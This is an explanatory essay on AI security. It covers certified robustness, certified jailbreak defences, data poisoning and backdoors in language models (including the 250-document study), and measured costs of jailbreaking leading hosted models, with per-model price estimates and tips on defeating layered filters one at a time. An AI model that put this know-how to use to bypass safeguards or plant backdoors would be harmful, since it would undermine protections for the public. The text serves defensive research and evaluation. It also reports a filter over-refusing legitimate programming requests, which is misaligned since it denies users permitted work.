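Researchers usually assume that the attacker can move an input by at most a fixed distance. For images they often use the L2 distance. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, which run from 0 to 1. If the attacker changes the numbers in the image by δ₁, δ₂, δ₃ and so on, the distance is

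√(δ₁² + δ₂² + δ₃² + …).

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in this research, has 150,528 of these numbers.

| Change to the photograph | L2 distance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 of the numbers change by 8/255 | 0.99 |
| Every number changes by 1/255, usually the smallest step an image file can record | 1.52 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.73 |
| Every pixel turns from black to white | 388 |

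For years, people tested their defences by trying the attacks they knew, which was unreliable. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 defences that later turned out to be weaker than reported. A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that no change to the input within a given distance, called the certified radius, can alter the classifier's answer, even with an attack nobody has thought of.

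### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get such a certificate for any classifier, however large. The method has five steps:

1. Add random noise to every number in the image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Let the classifier label the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh noise.
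4. Answer with the label that came up most often.
5. From the counts, calculate a probability pA that the winning label almost certainly reaches, and a probability pB that no other label exceeds.

The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

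The method works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. In this example the noise typically moves the image by about 194, more than 160 times R. A small change by the attacker shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the classifier sees nearly the same mixture of pictures as before. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst that a change of length d could do to any classifier with the same votes. It could reduce the winning label's probability to

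Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example this is 91% at a distance of 0.5, 63% at 1.0, and 50% at 1.16, where the label might stop winning. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

An attacker who turns one black pixel white moves the image by 1.73, which puts it outside the certified radius. The classifier will probably still recognise the panda, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The theorem is still true, because it only covers images inside the radius, but nothing limits the attacker to those images.

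Enlarging the certified radius is much harder than lengthening an encryption key. Cohen and his co-authors used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and according to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 images this way takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. With σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 1.9 at 99.9% confidence. To double that radius with more copies alone, the defender would need about 5 billion times as many. She can also increase σ, but more noise hides more of the picture and causes more mistakes.

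### The best certified results

Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The hardest common test is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, compare two newer forms of smoothing. The first, which Carlini and others proposed in 2022, uses an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from the copy before it is classified. The second, their own, uses a σ suited to each image.

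*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses a network whose output can change by at most K for each unit of change in the input, and it adds no noise. If the network's score for a two-way choice is f, no change to the input smaller than |f|/K can reverse the choice. This guarantee is certain, whereas smoothing has a small chance of error because it relies on random samples.

| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
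|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing (2019) | 57% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Smoothing with noise removal (2022) | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Smoothing with σ chosen for each image (2025) | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Network with a limited rate of change (2026) | 41.0% | | 22.4% | |

The first column gives the accuracy of the version used at radius 1.0. The two older methods use the best σ for each radius, so a defender who knows the radius she needs does better with the 2022 method. The 2025 method gives one system that performs fairly well at several radii. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) claim a further record on ImageNet, achieved by training the classifier on the noise that causes it to make the most errors.

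Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 has risen from 37% to more than half since 2019, but turning one pixel from black to white still changes an image by more than that radius.

### Do real attackers stay within the radius?

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers seldom face this limit. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing case. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a copyright filter, but can crop the picture or add a wide border because viewers don't mind. Researchers often imagine an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but the attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time.

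The L2 distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel makes a difference that hardly anyone can see, but it changes most of the pixel values, and the distance is large.

Gilmer and colleagues tested an attacker who ignores the limit. They took the best defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within the limit its designers assumed. When they altered the background and left the digit legible, the defence failed every time. They then drew a line across each image in a random direction, without using any knowledge of how the classifier worked. Half the time, they caused an error within six tries.

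An attacker may succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The 2019 classifier with σ = 0.5 mislabels 43% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, so an attacker who will accept any error has a 68% chance of success in two tries. A defender who accepts more ordinary mistakes in return for a larger radius makes this attack easier.

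One of the co-authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them, and use them against other models. He would choose between classifiers by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one such comparison, a defence that made more ordinary mistakes was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The 7.1% threshold depends on attackers using the method in the test, so the objection that they will use another still stands.

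Supporters of this research reply that robustness to small changes is a necessary first step. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that the assumed attacker is "highly limited", but argues that a classifier that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public ranking of defences, describes robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. This narrow claim is sound, because an attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too.

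The reply is less convincing as a reason to expect security later. Goodfellow and others had meant the small-change problem as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions did not seem to. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress on the RobustBench ranking has plateaued in recent years, well short of perfect scores.

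A second reply is that some attackers do face a limit. A spammer can misspell words to get past a filter, but people must still be able to read his advertisement. Malware must still work after its author disguises it. Gilmer and colleagues accept such cases. They praise earlier work on spam that limited how many features of a message the attacker could change and gave a realistic reason for the limit. A website can also limit a user's tries by banning him the first time he uploads a forbidden picture.

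These limits come from the attacker's purpose or from a service that enforces them, and few of them resemble an L2 radius. A defender could enforce an L2 radius only by comparing each image with the original, and if she had the original, she could classify that instead.

### Certificates for language models

Smoothing does not transfer directly to text. A defender can add noise to an image by changing a pixel's brightness by 0.1, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that language models choose from a fixed vocabulary, so ordinary noise has no clear meaning for their inputs.

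SmoothLLM, an early certified defence for chatbots, changes random characters instead. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, alters some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its chance of stopping an attack as

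Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where α is the chance that the attack fails on one altered copy, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. If the attack survives most alterations and α is only 0.3, the defence succeeds 15% of the time.

The certificate therefore depends on how fragile the attacker's prompt is, because it assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds in practice. In tests of two kinds of attack, the success rate fell steadily as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. The paper proposes a weaker assumption, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, which the defender can estimate from data. This is more realistic,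 but the data come from known attacks, and an attacker can look for a prompt that survives misspelling. The image certificate doesn't have this weakness within its radius, because it covers every possible change there.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) is more ambitious. It analyses smoothing defences in general theoretically and presents a method that it claims can protect any language model, even one whose internal workings the defender can't see. It also reports that the method works against attackers who adapt to it. Success against the adaptive attacks in a test is useful evidence, but researchers developed certificates to replace evidence of this kind.

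Language models can also have numerical certificates when they classify numerical data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests models used to detect attacks in network traffic. At a radius of 0.05, the best certified accuracy was 100% on one dataset, 79% on another and 8% on a third, so a defender can't assume that a certificate that works well on one network will be useful on another.

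### How many poisoned examples a model can tolerate

An attacker can also plant harmful examples in a model's training data, which is called poisoning. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies predictions against an attacker who can add or remove a limited number of training examples. The defender assigns each example to one of k separate parts by a rule that depends only on that example, trains one classifier on each part, and lets the classifiers vote. Adding or removing one example therefore affects only one part and changes at most one vote.

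Suppose 60 of 100 classifiers vote for "cat" and 30 for "dog". If the attacker adds 14 examples and turns 14 votes from cat to dog, cat still wins by 46 to 44. With 15 he can force a tie. In general, the answer is safe against r added or removed examples if r is less than half the winner's lead. An altered example counts as one removal and one addition, because it may go to a different part of the training data.

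Levine and Feizi could certify the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The results differ because each classifier learns from only a fraction of the data, and a few examples are enough to learn MNIST's digits but not photographs.

Later, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by arranging for each part of the data to help train several classifiers. There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an unproven upper bound on the poisoning any defence can tolerate, and argues that both voting methods come within a constant factor of it if they use the most data-efficient learner. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against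 Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

### The 250-document study

Developers train large language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. Many researchers had expected the size of these collections to give some protection. They assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the text, so he would have to write more to attack a model trained on a larger collection.

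Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and ran each combination three times, which made 72 models.

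The backdoor was deliberately harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers measured how much the trigger increased perplexity, a standard score of how unpredictable text is, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack did not succeed.

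The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to make up 0.1% of the text, the share used in an earlier study. The calculation assumes 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the experiment.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents in 0.1% of the text | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
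| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same 250 documents were enough for both, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution of the planted documents. Adding clean text did not raise the attack-cost curve at all, and it may even have helped the attacker, because a larger collection gives him more places to plant documents.

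Smaller experiments gave similar results. The researchers took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers also poisoned the later training stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply when the trigger appeared. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

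Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product or test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the safety training that follows. Earlier studies of this were inconclusive. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complicated misbehaviour might also take more documents to plant than gibberish does. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results don't establish that the number of documents needed stays the same for much larger models.

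Even so, the result is strong evidence against treating dilution as a safety margin. The defender had been measuring poisoned data as a percentage of the training set, but its effect on the models depended on the number of poisoned samples.

To tolerate 250 poisoned documents by voting instead, a defender would need at least 501 separately trained models, even if they all agreed. If she divided the 260 billion tokens among them, each would learn from about 520 million, less than a twentieth of what the smallest model in the study was normally trained on. She would also have to run all 501 models for every question and decide which differently worded answers counted as the same vote.

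She has one advantage over the defender of an image classifier, because the attacker has to plant his documents before she trains the model. She can inspect the data before training and test the model afterwards. But a filter that caught 90% of poisoned documents would only force him to write 2,500 instead of 250. For the filter to be a reliable defence, she also needs to limit how many documents any one person can get into the collection.

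## What it costs to defeat the safeguards of hosted AI models

Once a hosted model (one that people use through the developer's own service) has been trained, most attackers can reach it only by sending it requests. The developer can read each request, refuse it, or close the account that sent it, but can't lock the whole service after ten suspicious requests, because millions of ordinary people use it too. Protection therefore depends largely on how much work it takes to find a request that gets through. Red teams, people paid to attack a system to test it, have measured this work for several leading models.

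### The layers around a hosted model

Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. They also add filters, usually smaller models, that check the user's request before the main model answers it and the answer before the user sees it. Some developers also monitor internal signals, the numbers a model computes while it composes an answer, which can show that the answer is dangerous even when its wording is disguised. Staff and software then search past conversations for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. OpenAI combines refusals, filters and searches of past conversations, and is more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

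Several layers can protect much better than one, but how much better depends on what the attacker can learn from a refusal. Suppose there are three layers, and he needs up to 1,000 tries to find a way past each. If he can't tell which layer stopped him, he has to get past all three at once, which could take a billion tries. If each layer's refusal is recognisable, he needs at most 3,000 tries because he can solve the layers one at a time, as he could with a password that the computer checks in blocks. A developer can prevent this by giving the same refusal whichever layer acted.

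### Minutes and hours of expert work

The load on these safeguards is the queries, expert hours and money an attacker uses to defeat them. A developer can limit the queries, but not the hours an attacker spends thinking between them. The return on this effort depends on the type of jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak makes the model answer one question, while a universal jailbreak makes it answer most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemistry or hacking. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak, and each further use takes no more than an ordinary query.

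The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, often with the models' developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. It also compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer requests about biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

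The 40-fold difference overstates how much stronger the second model was, because it partly reflects the difference between discovering a jailbreak and reusing one. In the first test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time spent discovering it. In the second, he had to develop a new jailbreak. If he had published it and the developer had done nothing, the next attacker might also have needed only minutes. The second model was still a real improvement, because its developer had blocked the easy attacks, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its expert.

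The improvement was also uneven. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*). More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

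Safeguards against hacking have since become stronger, at least at some companies. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That chatbot was probably GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test.

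Six or seven hours of a specialist's time might cost one or two thousand dollars. That is a serious obstacle for someone who is merely curious, but not for a criminal group. The skill may be harder to get than the money, since few people can do this work and most of them wouldn't do it for a criminal.

### Filters that took thousands of hours to test

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's own filters, which were trained on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that, for most of the test questions, drew out answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

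The early version also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic's adjusted version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unfiltered model, but used 23.7% more computing power. In February 2025 the company invited the public to try to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying, and four got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

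The participants worked for an average of 11 hours each. Almost all of them failed, but together they found a break that anyone could then have used. A developer who looked only at individual attackers might have wrongly concluded that 11 hours was not enough. Attackers' hours of searching add up, like traffic in a denial-of-service attack, as long as the successful attacker shares what he found.

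A developer can strengthen a filter only so far before it refuses too many harmless requests. Chemists, for example, won't use a model that blocks every question about chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports progress on this problem. The newer system uses lightweight monitors to flag suspicious conversations and examines only those more closely, which takes about one-fortieth of the computation needed to examine every conversation that way. It refuses about 1 in 2,000 requests in ordinary traffic and performed well in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. These results are good evidence that the filter is better, but they don't establish how long a successful attack would take.

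### A price for each model

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has tried to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July 2026. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 that he expected to work.

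The researchers tried each combination on harmful requests in five domains: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear material, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they first used 8 requests per domain and then 24 new ones, and dropped any combination that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

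The table also gives the share of requests without a jailbreak that each company's system blocked before the model produced anything. Each share is an average over the study's two sets of requests.

| Model | Biology requests blocked | Requests blocked in the other domains | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
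|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 11% | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 0.3% | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 27% | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one in 16 random combinations worked against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's combinations, 77% worked against Grok and 46% against Gemini, so an attacker with his experience would probably need only two or three tries.

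Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. All four companies' systems blocked most biology requests before the model answered. Google's system blocked almost nothing in the other domains, and Gemini had universal jailbreaks in all of them. This suggests that filtering requests makes a large difference. It isn't the only defence that works, since the researchers found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's model in chemistry or explosives, even though OpenAI's system let most of those requests through to the model.

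#### What the dollar figures leave out

The costs include only the price of the queries, not the researchers' wages or the work of building the software that combines the techniques. An attacker would have to rebuild that software or steal it. Timm and colleagues regard their figures as a way to compare models rather than as the price every attacker would pay.

The estimates also depend on how the cost is calculated. For hacking alone, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24, which is the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those found may be slight variations of each other. The study's second estimate, which accounts for this and for the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, is $206. The cost rises to $954 if the attacker tests every combination thoroughly instead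 of discarding the bad ones early. The models ranked in the same order under every method, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single price.

The software that judged the answers missed about 24% of the responses that human reviewers considered successful jailbreaks, and wrongly counted 2% of the unsuccessful ones as successful. The true number of working jailbreaks may therefore be higher. The test also doesn't penalise a model for refusing harmless questions, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

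#### Why no success gives only a lower bound

If 1,000 random combinations all fail, some of the other 100 million may still work. The researchers can only say how rare the successful ones are likely to be. If a share p of all combinations worked, the chance of seeing 1,000 failures in a row would be

(1 − p)^1000.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. With 95% confidence, no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 work, so an attacker who picks at random should expect to try at least 330 before one works. Timm and colleagues estimate that this would cost at least $14,200 in any one domain.

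The lower bound depends on how long the researchers searched as well as how strong the model is. If they had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the bound would have been about ten times as high for the same model. The bound also applies only to attackers who search in the same way. The researchers deliberately left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompts based on the model's responses.

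This omission matters a great deal. Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak with either search, but AISI's experts had found one that spring, apparently in about six hours. OpenAI may have fixed that weakness before July. Still, six hours of an expert's time would cost much less than $14,000, so we shouldn't expect the attacker to choose the random search. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The leaderboard excludes adaptive attacks like this one.

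The leaderboard is better at identifying weak safeguards than at certifying strong ones. A model that an attacker can break for $58 with public techniques is badly protected, but a result of "more than $14,000" doesn't prove that a model is well protected, because an attacker could still succeed with a better method or more patience.

### How many tries the attacker gets

Researchers often report the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds without making clear how many tries it had. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published attacks and gave each the same number of queries per request. On a small open-weight model, the ranking of two attacks changed with the number of queries allowed.

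| Queries allowed per request | Attack that uses another AI model to improve its prompts | Attack that makes random variations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

A developer could truthfully report that this model resists the second attack on more than half of the requests or on only 4% of them, depending on how many tries the attacker gets. Either figure means little unless the developer also reports the number of tries.

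If every query had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n queries would be

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If every query had the same chance of success, that chance would have to be about 11% for 43.5% of requests to succeed within 5 queries, and practically every request would then succeed within 100. The actual figure was 96%, which suggests that a few requests were much harder than the rest. A developer therefore can't reliably predict the effect of 100 queries from a test with 5.

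The full comparison by He and colleagues covers only open-weight models and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, none of which has the layers of protection of today's best hosted models. An attack they designed themselves succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5 within 20 queries. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and Timm and colleagues' results suggest that its successors are much harder to break.

OpenAI now takes the number of attempts into account in one of its tests, described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes for a budget of n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is the right standard for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

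A higher refusal rate can still greatly increase the number of attempts an attacker needs. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average against Astra and two or three against Sol. OpenAI warns that it designed its fixed set of test prompts to break earlier models, which makes those models look worse in comparison. The system card's jailbreak tests also leave out the filters that protect the model in normal use, so the full system should be harder to break.

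### Whether a jailbreak makes the answers worse

A jailbreak would be less useful to an attacker if it made the model less accurate. If an attacker needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance of a plan without mistakes is 36%. If the jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy to 90%, that chance falls to 12%, and the attacker may not know enough to find the mistakes.

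Early research suggested that jailbreaking a model could make its answers much less accurate. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) called this loss the jailbreak tax, and found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 92%. Developers can no longer count on it. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. Similarly, AISI's jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

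The leaderboard's reviewers looked for specific, usable instructions but did not check whether they were correct. AISI also cautions that a model's willingness to answer doesn't show how much danger follows, because a novice may be unable to use even an accurate answer. Inaccurate answers, or an inability to use accurate ones, make a jailbreak less valuable to some attackers, but neither depends on the safeguards.

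### What bans and patches add

Red teams usually work with the developer's permission, so their tests may not capture all the effort and resources a real attack takes. A real attacker has to search for a way past the safeguards while the developer tries to detect him. As He and colleagues point out, repeated harmful queries can lead to warnings, restrictions and suspended accounts.

Suppose a search sets off the filters 10,000 times and the developer closes an account after 20 alarms. The attacker then needs 500 accounts. If each costs $20, the bans add $10,000 to the cost of the search, but if accounts are free, the bans add only some inconvenience. As with any Sybil attack, the strength of this limit depends on how well the developer verifies users' identities. Bans are most effective against automated attacks, which tend to need many queries. An expert who plans carefully and sends few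 queries is harder for the developer to detect.

The developer of a hosted model can also repair a weakness after someone has found it, and changing that one system can make the jailbreak useless to everyone at once. OpenAI tests each new model against jailbreaks that earlier tests revealed. An attacker who spent seven hours on a jailbreak may therefore have to start again after a few days. But the developer can only repair weaknesses she knows about, and an attacker who keeps his method secret and uses it sparingly may have it for months.

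Repairs also inconvenience honest users. In June 2026 Anthropic temporarily withdrew one of its Claude models under US government controls after someone found a narrow jailbreak. The company objected that every deployed model has weaknesses of this kind. According to F5, a security company, the government lifted the controls after 18 days, and the model returned with a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of tests. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks some legitimate programming requests. Developers could hardly keep a model in service if they had to withdraw it for every narrow jailbreak, and adding a filter for each one would lead to more and more mistaken refusals.

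These measures strengthen the case that safeguards hold back many attackers. Someone who would give up after an hour, or who has one account and no special skill, is unlikely to get through the best systems. Developers still don't know how many attackers would work longer than that, so they have to estimate the number in their safety cases.

### Moving to the weakest provider

An attacker who wants help with a chemical weapon usually doesn't care which company's model provides it, so his cost is the lowest price of breaking any model that is good enough for his purpose. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models ten times as hard to break, an attacker who was satisfied with Grok 4.5 would still have paid about $58 in July 2026.

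If the strongest developers' models are much more capable than the rest, their safeguards keep the most dangerous help out of reach until other developers catch up. AISI calls this period an adaptation buffer, because governments and companies can use it to prepare. The buffer is short if capabilities converge faster than safeguards do. F5 Labs (2026) found in July that the latest flagship models had average performance scores between about 38% and 53%, while their scores on its security index ranged from 16 to 93.

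Trying several providers also makes the attacker more likely to be caught. Each company can notice his failed attempts, and he may give up or draw police attention before he finds a weak model. This helps only if the companies look for such attempts and warn each other. If he starts with the weakest model, the other companies may never have an attempt to detect.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every provider. Developers would have to resist the kinds of attack in the leaderboard, using defences that competitors have already publicly described and deployed. The proposal is sensible because attackers who can choose between models can pick the cheapest to defeat, so their price rises only if the lowest price does. The standard would leave adaptive attacks for later versions, and it would have to cover every capable model, not only the four tested.

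The weakest models can improve quickly. Grok 4.3 scored 16.25, the lowest of the flagships that F5 Labs compared in July. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks a newer version, Grok 4.7 High, third with 93.31. The two editions' scores may not be fully comparable, since Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 93.08 to 98 under the same name, but a scale change of that size would explain little of Grok's gain. If the gain is real, an attacker now has to look for another weak provider or run an open-weight model on his own computer, where no developer can filter his requests or close his account.

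## Safety cases that rest on how much effort an attacker will spend

A red team can measure how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards, but the developer still has to judge whether real attackers would keep trying for that long. She can set out her reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under particular conditions. She breaks one broad claim into narrower ones and gives evidence for each.

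*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Its developer claims that, with the safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than a chosen amount, T, to the harm she expects each year, which she could measure in deaths or money. She has to show only that breaking the safeguards takes more time than most would-be attackers will spend, not that it is impossible. Her claim therefore rests on a limit on attackers' resources, in this case their time.

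### Measuring the time a novice would lose

The attacker in this safety case is a novice who works alone, has little or no relevant experience, and has less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues count his project as an attempt only if he spends more than two weeks on it, and they assume nobody could succeed in less time.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps of such a project. Red-teamers then try to get the protected assistant to answer them, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

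These times are a cautious estimate only if novices would do no better than the red team. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire specialists, pay them a bonus for succeeding, and replace those who do much worse than the others. Red-teamers should own no shares in the company, because shareholders would gain if the model passed. They should also have everything a novice could get, including money to buy jailbreaks on the black market.

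The effect of bans and identity checks has to be measured separately, because a red-teamer who keeps losing his account has little time to look for jailbreaks. The developer leaves the red-teamer's account open, tells him each time he would have been banned, and adds the time he would have needed to get a new account to his total. A second red team measures that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. If a new account takes three days to get and a red-teamer would have been banned five times, the developer adds 15 days.

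A novice who can buy verified accounts loses hardly any time. The developer would therefore overestimate the delay unless the second red team could also buy them or the experts allowed for such purchases.

The imaginary developer also updates the model and its filters every 24 hours, using jailbreaks that the filters catch, people post online, or finders report for a reward. The argument depends on these frequent updates, because if a universal jailbreak kept working, having to find it would hardly delay a project of several months.

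### From lost time to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues convert the lost time into expected harm with what they call an uplift model. Uplift is the extra help that an attacker gets from the AI. For any version of the assistant, the expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, taken over all times t from zero upwards,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average harm from a successful one, f(t) describes how many attackers would spend a time t before giving up, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends that long. The integral weights the chance of success at each length of time by the share of attackers who would persist for that long.

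The developer needs three versions of the success curve p(t): p_none if she releases no assistant, p_pre for the assistant without safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with them. The uplift that she compares with her threshold is

U = R_post − R_none.

The printed equation for R_none uses the curve p_pre, apparently by mistake, since the paper defines p_none for this case. Using p_pre would also make the model useless. Safeguards can only slow the attacker down, so R_post could never exceed R_none, and every assistant would seem to add no risk.

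The red team's measurements come in when the developer works out p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

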